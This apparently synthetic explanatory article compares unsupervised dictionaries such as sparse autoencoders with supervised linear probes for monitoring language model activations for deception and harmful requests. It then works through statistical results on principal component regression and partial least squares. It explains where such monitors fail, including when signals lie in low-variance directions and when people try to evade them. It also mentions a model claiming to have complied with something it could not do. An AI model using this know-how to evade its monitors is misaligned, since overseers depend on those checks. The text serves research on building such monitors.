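# General unsupervised dictionaries versus task-specific supervised probes for safety monitoring

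## Dictionaries, probes and the choice between them

A monitor is a system that scores a language model's inputs, outputs or internal activity while the model is in use, and flags some of it for attention. Safety monitors check for things like requests for help with a biological weapon, deception of the user, or attempts to conceal a forbidden action. Many monitors read only text, while others read the numbers the model computes to produce it. Monitors that read these numbers have become more important as models have become able to reason without writing the reasoning down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this growing ability as one reason for a change of priorities at the AI developer Anthropic.

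An engineer can build this kind of internal monitor in two ways. The first is to train a detector on labelled examples of the behaviour. The detector is usually a probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers and compares it with a threshold. The second is to learn a dictionary, a broad set of patterns in the model's activity, from unlabelled data and then search it for entries relevant to the behaviour. The choice matters most when there are few or no examples to label, because the behaviour is rare or nobody has imagined it yet.

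### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called an activation. Most work on monitors takes activations from the residual stream, which *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all layers up to the chosen one.

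An activation h with 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is another list of 4,000 numbers, w. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score, w·h, that measures how far the activation lies along the direction. A single direction can be enough to detect a concept if the linear representation hypothesis holds. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes this hypothesis as the idea that neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activation spaces.

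A model produces activations for every token in a message, but a monitor usually needs one score for the whole message. The simplest method is to use only the last token's activations, since the model has processed the rest of the message by that point. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, also tried averaging the activations over tokens, taking the maximum of each component, and using a weighted average.

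### Detectors built from labels

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, so that the example is small enough to check by hand. The first rises with the formality of the text and the second with deceit. Someone has labelled eight replies, four deceptive (the positive examples) and four honest (the negative examples). The deceptive replies happen to be more formal on average because of how they were collected.

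The simplest detector is the difference vector, μ₁ − μ₀, which is the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. In the example, the means are (1, 3) and (−1, 0), so the difference vector is (2, 3). The natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two means, which is 4.5 here. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses this rule. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the difference vector to separate true statements from false ones and called the method mass-mean probing.

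The difference vector takes no account of how widely the examples of one class scatter. Formality varies a great deal within each class, with a variance of 4, while the second number has a variance of only 1. A correction known as whitening multiplies the difference vector by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix S, which records how much each number varies within a class and how the numbers vary together:

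w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

In the example, the two numbers vary independently within each class, so the correction simply divides each entry by its variance, which turns (2, 3) into (0.5, 3). The scores change as follows.

| Activation | Label | Score along (2, 3) | Score along (0.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | deceptive | 18 | 13.5 |
| (3, 2) | deceptive | 12 | 7.5 |
| (−1, 4) | deceptive | 10 | 11.5 |
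| (−1, 2) | deceptive | 4 | 5.5 |
| (1, 1) | honest | 5 | 3.5 |
| (1, −1) | honest | −1 | −2.5 |
| (−3, 1) | honest | −3 | 1.5 |
| (−3, −1) | honest | −9 | −4.5 |

With the threshold at 4.5, the plain difference vector misses one informal lie and wrongly flags one formal honest reply. The whitened vector makes no mistakes.

Statisticians call the whitened version linear discriminant analysis, which dates back to Ronald Fisher in 1936. It maximises the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. Sadeghi and Becker note that if both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, no other score separates them better. For a real model, however, S has several thousand rows and columns, and an estimate from fewer examples than that has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant λ to every diagonal entry of S before inverting it. In the example this gives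 (2/(4 + λ), 3/(1 + λ)), which equals (0.5, 3) when λ = 0 and approaches the proportions of the plain difference vector as λ grows.

The logistic probe reaches its direction by trial and adjustment instead of a formula. It turns the weighted sum into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and training adjusts w and the offset b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. A penalty on large weights keeps the fit from following every accident of the data. An L2 penalty charges for the sum of the squared weights; an L1 penalty charges for the sum of their absolute values, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes and the penalty is very weak, the probe tends towards the boundary with the widest possible margin on either side. For the eight replies that boundary is the horizontal line at 1.5, so the direction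 is (0, 1) and formality drops out altogether.

These three constructions can give quite different directions on real activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.07 between difference vectors and logistic probes, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Marks and Tegmark object that a logistic probe's direction can differ from the one along which the model represents truth, simply because the probe avoids interference from another feature that overlaps with truth. This is less of a problem for a monitor that only has to classify.

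*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) treats the logistic probe as the baseline for the field. Running the probe takes almost no extra compute because the model already produces the activations when it answers.

### Dictionaries learned without labels

The other approach starts with a large collection of unlabeled activations from ordinary text. It aims to find a set of directions whose weighted sums can approximate any activation.

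Principal components are the simplest such dictionary. The first is the direction along which the mean-centred activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first M components reconstruct the centred activations with the smallest squared error that any M directions can achieve. Principal component regression (PCR) makes a detector by fitting a classifier or a regression to the activations' scores on the leading components. Partial least squares (PLS) also uses the labels to choose the components, favouring ones that vary together with the quantity to be predicted. Tillman and Mossing reproduced a method that uses the first principal component of the differences between pairs of activations as the detector, and needs labels only to decide which end means "yes".

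A set of principal components can have no more members than the activation has dimensions, and a typical activation has some weight on all of them. Both properties fit poorly with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving the concepts nearly perpendicular directions. Any one passage of text involves only a few of those concepts. If the hypothesis is right, a better dictionary would have very many entries and use only a few at a time.

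A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns a dictionary of this sort. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every entry, or latent, from the activation x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is either off or on to some degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions dᵢ of the active latents, each in proportion to its strength, along with a constant c:

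x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, which falls as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. The sum multiplied by λ is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active latent. Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction dᵢ, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making strengths tiny and directions long. The loss does not refer to any behaviour that a monitor might look for.

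Other versions enforce sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths for each activation; the one Tillman and Mossing trained for GPT-4o had about half a million latents, with 64 active per token. JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so a monitor can compute one latent without computing the others. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token.

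The latents have no labels after training. To interpret one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they share, or have a language model write the description, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and images; others respond to sarcastic praise or to someone biding their time. Recent work has also returned to using the model's own neurons as a dictionary, which requires no training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their descriptions and by the texts that activate them.

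### From a dictionary to a detector

Turning a dictionary into a monitor for one behaviour requires choosing the relevant latents, and this step usually requires labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) give the standard recipe for an SAE probe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They pass every labelled activation through the encoder and rank the latents by the absolute difference between their mean strength on positive examples and on negative ones. They then fit a logistic probe with an L1 penalty to the top k latents alone. They mostly used a k of 16, for a probe that a person can read, or 128, for better performance; Tyagi and Heimersheim used 1,024. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that the ranking can favour a latent that merely has large values over one with smaller values that separates the classes more cleanly.

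Suppose an SAE trained on two-number activations has learned four latents, one for the positive and one for the negative direction along each axis. The encoder turns the deceptive reply (3, 4) into the strengths 3, 0, 4, 0, and the decoder reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. The eight labelled replies give these averages.

| Latent | Direction | Mean, deceptive | Mean, honest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
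| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With k = 1, the recipe keeps latent 3. Its strengths are 4, 2, 4 and 2 on the deceptive replies and 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the honest ones, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them perfectly, as the logistic probe did. The two methods agree because this dictionary happens to contain the right direction. A dictionary containing only the first principal component of the eight points would do worse than even the plain difference vector, because that component, roughly (0.87, 0.50), leans towards formality.

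### How to measure a detector

Most studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect detector gets 1, and chance is 0.5. The eight replies make 16 pairs of one lie and one honest reply. The difference vector orders 15 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.94. The whitened vector gets 1, and the single principal component gets 0.81.

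A working monitor needs a threshold, but AUROC does not depend on one. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore also report recall, the share of positive examples that score above the threshold, at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of negative examples also score above it. Even that rate may be too high for a behaviour that is rare in use, since a million harmless conversations would still set off 10,000 alarms.

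These figures hold only for data similar to the data that produced them. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. Kantamneni and colleagues created shifts by translating the test texts into another language, or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained detectors of harmful requests on some jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals) and tested them on others. Shifts do the most damage to detectors that rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't reliably connected to the behaviour, such as formality in the worked example. In the Google DeepMind data, the harmful and harmless prompts at first differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket.

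### The arguments for each route

The argument for learning a dictionary first rests on five premises.

1. The dictionary contains the concept. If models represent concepts as directions and use few of them at a time, an SAE trained on enough varied text should recover the directions that matter for safety along with the rest.

2. A few latents are enough, so the detector needs fewer labels. Choosing among existing latents is an easier problem than fitting thousands of free weights. Templeton and colleagues describe the dictionary as a one-time cost, after which a few well-chosen prompts, or even one, typically suffice to find the relevant latents, while a conventional probe could require a purpose-built dataset for each concept.

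3. Those latents hold up on new data. Smith and colleagues reasoned before their experiments that a probe on a few latents would capture only the concepts most important to the task, whereas a probe on the whole activation has more room to pick up subtle spurious correlations.

4. People can read the latents. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, reduced a bioweapons detector to a tree of three checks: whether the text mentions dangerous pathogens, whether it concerns making something into an aerosol, and whether it concerns keeping a pathogen viable. An engineer can see at once if such a detector depends on something irrelevant.

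5. The dictionary covers behaviours that nobody labelled. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, it claimed to have complied; looking at the active latents, they noticed one for internal conflict that they say they might not have predicted. Peng and colleagues make this the main use of SAEs, which they recommend for discovering unknown concepts even if other methods are better at acting on known ones.

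One argument for direct supervision is that a probe is trained only to separate the two classes, while an SAE is trained to reconstruct everything in the activation, most of which has no bearing on the behaviour. The probe can also use any direction, including one that blends many concepts and matches no single latent. Because the latents are computed from the activation, they can't hold more information about the behaviour than the activation does. Peng and colleagues, though enthusiastic about SAEs, say that a reconstruction holds strictly less.

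Supporters of direct supervision can answer the other premises too. Labelled examples of harmful behaviour may be scarce, but a model in normal use produces plenty of harmless activity for a probe to learn from. Varying the training data can guard against spurious correlations. Marks and Tegmark, for example, added negated versions of their statements so that a superficial cue would mislead the probe half the time. A probe is also simpler to build, and Bricken and colleagues grant that it may be the better choice where performance matters more than an interpretable detector. A dictionary may well have a latent for a behaviour that nobody has imagined, but somebody still has to notice it among millions of others.

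The choice between a dictionary and a probe may depend largely on how many labels are available. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression, which learns only to tell classes apart, with naive Bayes, which first models what the members of each class look like. Logistic regression had the lower error when data were plentiful, but naive Bayes could approach its own, higher error limit much faster, so it could be more accurate when examples were few. The parallel with SAEs is loose, since naive Bayes uses labels from the start, but the case for a dictionary depends on a similar trade-off, a better detector with few labels in return for a worse one with many.

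## When the largest components miss the signal

The argument for starting with a learned dictionary assumes that the dictionary will contain whatever a monitor later needs. Statisticians have argued about a simple version of this assumption since the 1950s. They often want to predict one quantity, called the response, from many overlapping measurements, called predictors. Principal component regression keeps the largest components of the predictors without regard to the response, so it may preserve much of their variance and still leave out the part that predicts the response.

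### Two temperatures

An airport records the air temperature, T₁, and the dew point, T₂, the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water vapour. Both are high in summer and low in winter. If we standardize each variable to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.98, the principal components are the sum and difference of the standardized variables, each divided by √2 to give its direction a length of 1.

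| Component | Formula | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (T₁ + T₂)/√2 | 1 + 0.98 = 1.98 | 99% |
| Second | (T₁ − T₂)/√2 | 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 | 1% |

Let the response be y = T₁ − T₂, a measure of how dry the air is. Its covariance with T₁ + T₂ equals the variance of T₁ minus the variance of T₂, which is zero, so a regression on the first component predicts the mean of y every day. If the two temperatures are 1.1 and 0.9 on Monday and 0.9 and 1.1 on Tuesday, the first component is the same on both days, while y changes from 0.2 to −0.2. Rebuilding the measurements from the first component gives 1.0 and 1.0 on both days. This reconstruction has a small squared error, which sparse autoencoders are also trained to keep small, but it contains no information about y.

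An ordinary least-squares regression on both temperatures would find the weights 1 and −1, because it uses y. Either temperature alone would explain only 1% of the variance in the difference, since its correlation with the difference is 0.1.

There is still a good reason to drop small components. When y contains noise, the variance of the estimated weight on a component is inversely proportional to the component's variance. The estimated weight on the difference therefore has 99 times the variance of the weight on the sum, and with few observations it may be useless. Dropping the component removes this instability but biases the prediction, which now lacks whatever the component contributed.

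*A note on the variance in principal component regression* (van der Veen, 2023) shows that leaving out a relevant component can also make the remaining estimates less precise, because the lost signal becomes part of the unexplained noise. In its example, which uses seven predictors to model the costs of 158 American electricity companies in 1970, keeping only the first three components raised the standard errors of five of the seven slopes. The standard error for the wage rate rose from 0.016 to 0.047.

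### Variance and alignment

The same reasoning works for any number of predictors. Suppose that the response is a weighted sum of the predictors plus noise, y = β·x + e, where the noise has variance s². Let aₖ be the direction of component k and vₖ its variance. The components are uncorrelated, so each adds its own amount, (β·aₖ)²vₖ, to the variance of y. The squared correlation between y and component k is that amount as a share of the whole:

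rₖ² = (β·aₖ)²vₖ / (s² + (β·a₁)²v₁ + (β·a₂)²v₂ + …)

Cook's *Rejoinder* (2007) gives this formula for the first component. A component's usefulness depends on its variance, vₖ, and on its alignment with the response, β·aₖ. Unlabelled data give only the variance. In the temperature example, β is (1, −1), which is at right angles to the first component's direction, so that component wouldn't help however large its variance.

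*Some Cautionary Notes on the Use of Principal Components Regression* (Hadi and Ling, 1998) describes the case of total failure, where the last component accounts for the entire fit and the others contribute nothing. By the formula, this happens only when β is a multiple of the last component's direction, and so at right angles to all the others. SAS's *Should you use principal component regression?* (2017) suggests an easy way to construct such a response by defining it as the last component.

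The conditions for missing part of the signal are much weaker than for missing all of it. Cook points out that even a first component highly correlated with the response leaves some of the predictors' information unused unless β lies exactly along that component. Suppose that y is the first temperature component plus five times the second, without noise. The first component then contributes 1.98 to the variance of y, and the second contributes 25 × 0.02 = 0.5. The first component has a high correlation with y, 0.89, but leaves a fifth of the variance of y unexplained.

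One remedy is to compute all the components and choose among them by their relation to the response. Jolliffe, in *Principal Component Analysis* (2002), notes that Hadi and Ling's criticism no longer applies when the method is defined to include this kind of selection. The problem comes from discarding components before consulting the labels. However, Jolliffe also cites work by Mason and Gunst showing that significance tests have less power to detect the contribution of a low-variance component. Selection using only a few labelled examples can therefore easily miss a small but relevant component. Another remedy is partial least squares, which uses the response to construct the components.

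### Four cases from practice

The temperature example is a simplified version of a real one. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) objected to a rule that was then spreading through papers and textbooks: keep the components with large variances and reject the rest. Hotelling in 1957 and Massy in 1965 had already said that even the last component could be important, and Jeffers in 1967 had advised checking the response against every component.

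Jolliffe suspected that the best-known examples had encouraged the mistake. The important components were the first three of five in Kendall's example and the first six of thirteen in Jeffers's study of pit-prop strength. But Mardia and colleagues later judged the seventh, eighth and twelfth components of the pit-prop data important too. Jolliffe's note gives four examples in which low-variance components mattered, three of them from published work.

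| Example | Predictors | Important components | Share of variance in the small ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 9 | 1st, 3rd, 4th, 6th, 7th, 8th | 8th: 0.06% |
| Onset date of the Indian monsoon | 10 | 8th, 2nd, 10th | 10th: under 1% |
| Economics | 6 | 4th and 5th among them | 0.25% and 0.04% |
| Height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport | 3 | 3rd | 0.4% |

The Cardiff case is the most instructive because Jolliffe predicted the outcome from physics. Cloud-base height depends on humidity, and the gap between the air temperature and the dew point measures humidity. The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so their sum should account for most of the variance and their difference should end up in a small component. Jolliffe then tested this on records from 1966 to 1973, with sea-surface temperature as a third predictor. The last component, approximately the difference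 between the two temperatures, held 0.4% of the total variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud-base height.

The monsoon data, which Jolliffe's textbook gives in more detail, are less clear-cut and perhaps more typical. The first five components held 86% of the variance of the predictors but accounted for only about 30% of the variance in the onset date. The eighth and tenth together held less than 4% of the predictors' variance but accounted for 44% of the variance in the date. The second component was important by either measure, with 22% of both. Variance was therefore of some use as a guide, but selecting components by variance alone would have discarded much of the information needed to forecast the date.

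Four examples chosen to refute a rule can't show how often it fails. Jolliffe thought such cases "may be rather common in practice". Berk's experience with six data sets, published in 1984, suggested otherwise. Jolliffe replies in his textbook that several of those sets were special because all their predictors had strong positive correlations with one another and with the response. The first component of such data is a weighted average of all the predictors, so it is almost certain to correlate with the response.

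In *The Principal Problem with Principal Components Regression*, Smith and Artigue (2019) argue that a large number of candidate variables magnifies the failings of principal components regression, contrary to the common view that the method becomes more valuable in that setting. A language model's activations, with their thousands of dimensions, would be an extreme case.

### Telling two groups apart

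Most monitors separate two groups rather than predict a quantity. *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal Distributions* (Chang, 1983) showed that large variance is the wrong criterion for this task too. The paper addressed the usual practice in cluster analysis of reducing data to the largest components before looking for groups.

Suppose that a share p of the data comes from one group and 1 − p from the other. Both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance matrix, S, and their means differ by d. For a safety monitor, p would be the share of the unlabelled data that shows the behaviour, and d would be the difference vector. Someone who ignores the groups and computes principal components from all the data together is using the total covariance matrix

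V = S + p(1 − p)ddᵀ

where ddᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in d. The variance v along a component a therefore consists of the variance within the groups plus p(1 − p)(a·d)², which comes from the gap between their means. How well the component separates the groups depends on the size of the gap, a·d, relative to the spread within each group. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures this:

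D² = (a·d)² / (v − p(1 − p)(a·d)²)

Let θ = (a·d)²/v. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by v gives

D² = θ / (1 − p(1 − p)θ)

D² increases with θ, so θ ranks the components correctly. The variance v is in the denominator of θ, so for a given gap between the groups, a component with more variance is a worse detector.

A similar formula holds for a set of components. Let T be the sum of their θ values. The components are uncorrelated in the data as a whole, so the within-group covariance matrix of their scores is a diagonal matrix of their variances minus p(1 − p) times the products of their gaps. The standard formula for inverting a matrix of this kind gives

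D² = T / (1 − p(1 − p)T)

The best set of m components therefore consists of the m with the largest θ.

We can check this with the eight replies used earlier to compare detectors. Half were deceptive, the difference vector was (2, 3), and the within-class variances were 4 for formality and 1 for the number that tracked deceit.

| Components kept | Variance | θ, or the sum T | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
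| First only | 5.86 | 1.78 | 3.20 |
| Second only | 2.39 | 1.08 | 1.48 |
| Both | 8.25 | 2.86 | 10 |

The first component is the better of the two here, but dropping the second loses more than two-thirds of the squared distance. The second helps much more in combination with the first than alone, because it lets a detector cancel the variation in formality that blurs the first.

In the two-temperature example, the smaller component can be much better at separating foggy days from clear ones. Suppose half the days are foggy, and the foggy and clear means differ by 0.5 along the first component and by 0.2 along the second. Although the gap is wider along the first, θ is 0.25/1.98 = 0.13 there and 0.04/0.02 = 2 along the second. The squared distances are 0.13 and 4, which for bell-shaped groups correspond to an AUROC of 0.60 for the large component and 0.92 for the small one.

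This can also happen with real data. Jolliffe's textbook cites Townshend's study of satellite images in seven spectral bands, where the seventh component accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance but was important for distinguishing types of land cover.

The largest components work well if the two groups are so far apart that the gap between them accounts for most of the total variance. The first component then points roughly along d. This is less likely for a rare behaviour, because p(1 − p) shrinks along with p. When the gap accounts for less of the variance, θ would still identify the right components, but calculating it requires d, and estimating d usually requires labels. Chang's result therefore removes the justification for ranking components by variance but doesn't provide an alternative for someone who has only unlabelled data.

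### Why large components often work

Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey recommended the largest components in their 1977 textbook, quoted in Cook's *Fisher Lecture* (2007), even though they knew these could fail. They wanted combinations of predictors likely to help with a response nobody had specified yet, as the builder of a general dictionary does. They conceded that a "malicious person" who knew the predictors and how they would be combined could devise a response for which the choice was terrible, but they believed that nature, in a phrase they took from Einstein, was "tricky, but not downright mean".

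Cook also finds some support for their approach in Ronald Fisher's work. In 1924 Fisher was studying the effect of weather on wheat yields, with potentially more weather variables than years of harvest records. The usual practice was to plot each variable against the yield and keep those that seemed related. Fisher insisted on choosing them without reference to the yields. With many variables and few records, some will match the yields by chance, but a choice made without the labels (here, the yields) can't overfit them.

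Others did not share Mosteller and Tukey's trust in nature. David Cox had written in 1968 that there was no logical reason why the response should not be closely tied to the least important component. Jolliffe replied directly to Mosteller and Tukey that examples where nature was "downright mean" were easy to find.

Later work asked how the largest components would do if the weights linking predictors to the response were chosen without regard to the predictors' variances. Li (2007), in *Comment*, a response to Cook's lecture, simulated this with two predictors, drawing the variances and orientation of the two components at random and then drawing the weights β independently. The first component had the higher correlation with the response in about 65% of cases. A second way of drawing the covariance matrix gave 73.5%. Li explained this with the example of data that lie almost on a line.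 Any response that depends on such data must correlate with position along the line, because hardly anything else varies.

Li conjectured that this would hold for any number of predictors. Artemiou and Li (2009), in *On Principal Components and Regression*, proved a version of the conjecture, and Ni (2011), in *Principal Component Regression Revisited*, strengthened it. As Jones, Artemiou and Li (2020) describe them in *On the predictive potential of kernel principal components*, both theorems assume a response y = β·x + e, where the noise e is independent of the predictors x. β is random and equally likely to point in any direction. The covariance matrix of the predictors is also random, has no preferred orientation, and is independent of β. Under these assumptions, Artemiou and Li proved that, for any two components, the one with the larger variance is more likely than not to have the higher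 squared correlation with the response.

Ni's theorem, which needs stronger assumptions, gives the probability itself. Component i does better than component j when (β·aᵢ)²vᵢ exceeds (β·aⱼ)²vⱼ, or in other words when the ratio of β·aⱼ to β·aᵢ, ignoring its sign, is below √(vᵢ/vⱼ). If β is equally likely to point in any direction, this ratio follows a standard Cauchy distribution, and the probability that its size is below t is (2/π)arctan t. So for components with known variances,

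P(component i does better) = (2/π) arctan √(vᵢ/vⱼ)

and when the variances are themselves random, the theorem averages this over their possible values. In Li's first simulation the average is exactly 2/π, or about 64%, close to the simulated 65%.

| Variance of the larger component relative to the smaller | Probability that the larger correlates better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 99 (the two temperatures) | 94% |
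| 10,000 | 99.4% |

Later papers relaxed the requirement that the response be a weighted sum. Artemiou and Li (2013) extended the result to single-index models, where the response can be a curved function of one weighted sum. *On principal components regression with Hilbertian predictors* (Jones and Artemiou, 2018) extended it to more general predictors, including entire curves. Jones and colleagues covered kernel principal components, which are built from non-linear functions of the predictors, and placed no restriction on how the response depends on the predictors.

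Jones and colleagues also looked for the pattern in 140 real data sets from three collections. They computed the first five kernel components of each set and compared the components' correlations with the response. Higher-ranking components tended to have stronger correlations, and the first component's were considerably stronger than the rest. This evidence is much broader than Jolliffe's four examples, but it covers only the first five components, so it has little bearing on how often a signal lies far down the list.

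Another argument for the usual order doesn't depend on random directions. Jones and colleagues describe a proof by Hall and Yang that keeping the components in order of variance minimises the largest possible error in the fitted values. The reason is easiest to see when the length of β is fixed, because dropping component k then loses at most |β|²vₖ, which is smallest for the last component. Someone who knows nothing about the response and wants to limit the worst case should drop the smallest components first.

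### From a tendency to one behaviour

These results explain why principal component regression often works, and they indicate how much signal it loses on average. If β has a random direction, the expected signal along each component is proportional to the component's variance. Discarding components that hold 1% of the variance therefore discards 1% of the expected signal.

But the average is taken over possible responses, and a monitor for one behaviour has to predict only one. With the two temperatures, 94% of random responses correlate better with the sum and 6% with the difference. Dropping the second component removes more than half the signal for that 6%, and an airport that needs to predict one of those responses will get poor predictions every day. A team with fifty randomly directed targets of this kind should expect to lose most of the signal for about three of them, and the unlabelled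 data would not show which three.

The theorems also compare only two components at a time. In the monsoon data, the first component had almost nine times the variance of the eighth, so Ni's formula would give it a 79% chance of being the better predictor, yet the eighth explained eight times as much of the variation in onset date. When there are many components, the first may be likely to predict better than any given one of the others but still unlikely to be the best of all. Li called the tendency "a modest one" and did not expect the first of n components to have much more than a 1/n chance of being the best, so Li still expected a substantial gain from using the response to choose the directions.

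The assumption that every direction of β is equally likely also depends on the units of measurement. If the predictors are rescaled so that all the components have equal variance, and every direction is assumed equally likely in the new units, the large components lose their advantage and the probability for each pair is exactly one half. Neither choice of units is more neutral. In one data set on logos that Cook analysed, the first component had an R² of only 0.11 with the combination of predictors that carried the information about the response. Standardising each predictor to the same variance raised this to 0.60, though Cook adds that standardising does not always help. Chang likewise found that rescaling could change which components separated the groups best.

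Hall and Yang's guarantee has a similar limitation when the goal is detection. A small loss in the fitted values is unimportant only if the large variations in the response matter most. A detector needs a threshold between two groups, and a narrow gap between them works as well as a wide one if the spread within each group is small enough. The foggy days were much easier to detect along the direction where the two groups' means were closer together.

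There are also reasons to doubt that dangerous behaviours have random directions. An honest answer and a lie about the same subject usually share their topic, language and format, which are likely to account for much of the variation in a model's activations. The direction that separates them may be more like the difference between the two temperatures than their sum. Mosteller and Tukey also explicitly exclude the malicious person who knows the plan from their argument, but a misuse monitor has to deal with people who are trying to get past it, some of whom may know how it works.

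## What chemists learned from calibrating instruments

Chemists faced a similar choice between labelled and unlabelled directions when they began to replace slow laboratory tests with optical instruments. A near-infrared spectrometer shines light on a sample of ground wheat and records how much the sample reflects at each wavelength. To calibrate the instrument, a chemist takes samples whose protein the laboratory has already measured and works out a formula that converts the readings into a protein percentage. *Continuum Regression* (Stone and Brooks, 1990) describes a typical problem as having 25 samples and up to 700 wavelengths.

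With more wavelengths than samples, infinitely many weighted sums of the readings fit the calibration samples perfectly, so least squares alone doesn't determine which one to use. An engineer training a probe on a few dozen labelled activations of 4,000 numbers each has the same problem.

The readings also overlap heavily. In comments printed with Stone and Brooks's paper, the statistician P. J. Brown noted that the particle size of a ground solid shifts the whole reflectance curve up or down. Because this shift changes every reading at once, it tends to dominate the largest principal component, and the effect of protein may appear only in the smaller ones.

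### Partial least squares, step by step

Principal component regression (PCR) and partial least squares (PLS) follow the same steps and differ only in how they choose the weights of each component.

1. Subtract the mean from each predictor and from the response.
2. Choose the weights. PCR takes the direction of largest variance. PLS gives each predictor a weight proportional to its covariance with the response.
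3. Compute each sample's score, the weighted sum of its predictors.
4. Regress the response on the score, and subtract the fitted part from the response.
5. Regress each predictor on the score, and subtract the fitted part from the predictor.
6. Return to step 2 with what remains.

Chemists usually use cross-validation to decide when to stop adding components. They leave out one or more samples, fit the formula to the rest, predict the omitted samples, and repeat until every sample has been left out. They then choose the number of components that gives the smallest prediction error.

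PLS can also take a yes/no label as its response, with 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Suppose there are n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, n in total, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and an overall mean m. The covariances in step 2 are then proportional to

Σ(x − m)y = n₁(μ₁ − m) = (n₁n₀/n)(μ₁ − μ₀)

because only the positive examples contribute to the sum, and m = (n₁μ₁ + n₀μ₀)/n. The first PLS direction is therefore the difference vector, and a difference-vector detector is the same thing as PLS with one component.

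For the eight replies used earlier to compare detectors, the first PLS component has weights (2, 3) on formality and deceit. After steps 4 and 5, the remaining covariances with the label are proportional to (−3, 2), so the second component has a negative weight on formality. Regression on both components gives weights proportional to (0.5, 3), the whitened vector that produced no errors. With a full set of components, PLS always gives the same result as least squares, which for two classes has the same direction as linear discriminant analysis. Adding PLS components therefore moves the weights gradually from the plain difference vector to the fully whitened one.

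### One scale for four methods

Stone and Brooks showed that least squares, PLS and PCR maximise three versions of a single quantity. At each stage, their continuum regression looks for the direction with the largest value of

(correlation with the response)² × (variance of the score)^γ

subject to the weights having a total squared length of 1 and the new score being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. When γ = 0, variance has no influence and the result is least squares. When γ = 1, the product is proportional to the squared covariance, which gives PLS. As γ grows without limit, variance outweighs everything else and the result is PCR. The paper's own parameter is α = γ/(1 + γ), which puts the three methods at 0, ½ and 1.

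Ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty, also has a place on this scale. Let V be the covariance matrix of the predictors and c the list of their covariances with the response. The ridge weights are

w = (V + λI)⁻¹c

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ = 0, this is least squares. If λ is very large, V hardly matters and w points along c, the first PLS direction. Setting the derivative of the continuum criterion to zero gives the same formula for the first component, up to its length, with λ = γv/(1 − γ), where v is the variance of the resulting score. Ridge regression with a positive λ therefore covers the part of the scale from least squares to PLS. Beyond PLS, the formula needs a negative λ, which inflates the directions of large variance. Björkström and Sundberg (1999), in *A Generalized View on Continuum Regression*, proved that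 the connection doesn't depend on this particular criterion. Maximising any function of the correlation and the variance gives a direction proportional to a ridge solution.

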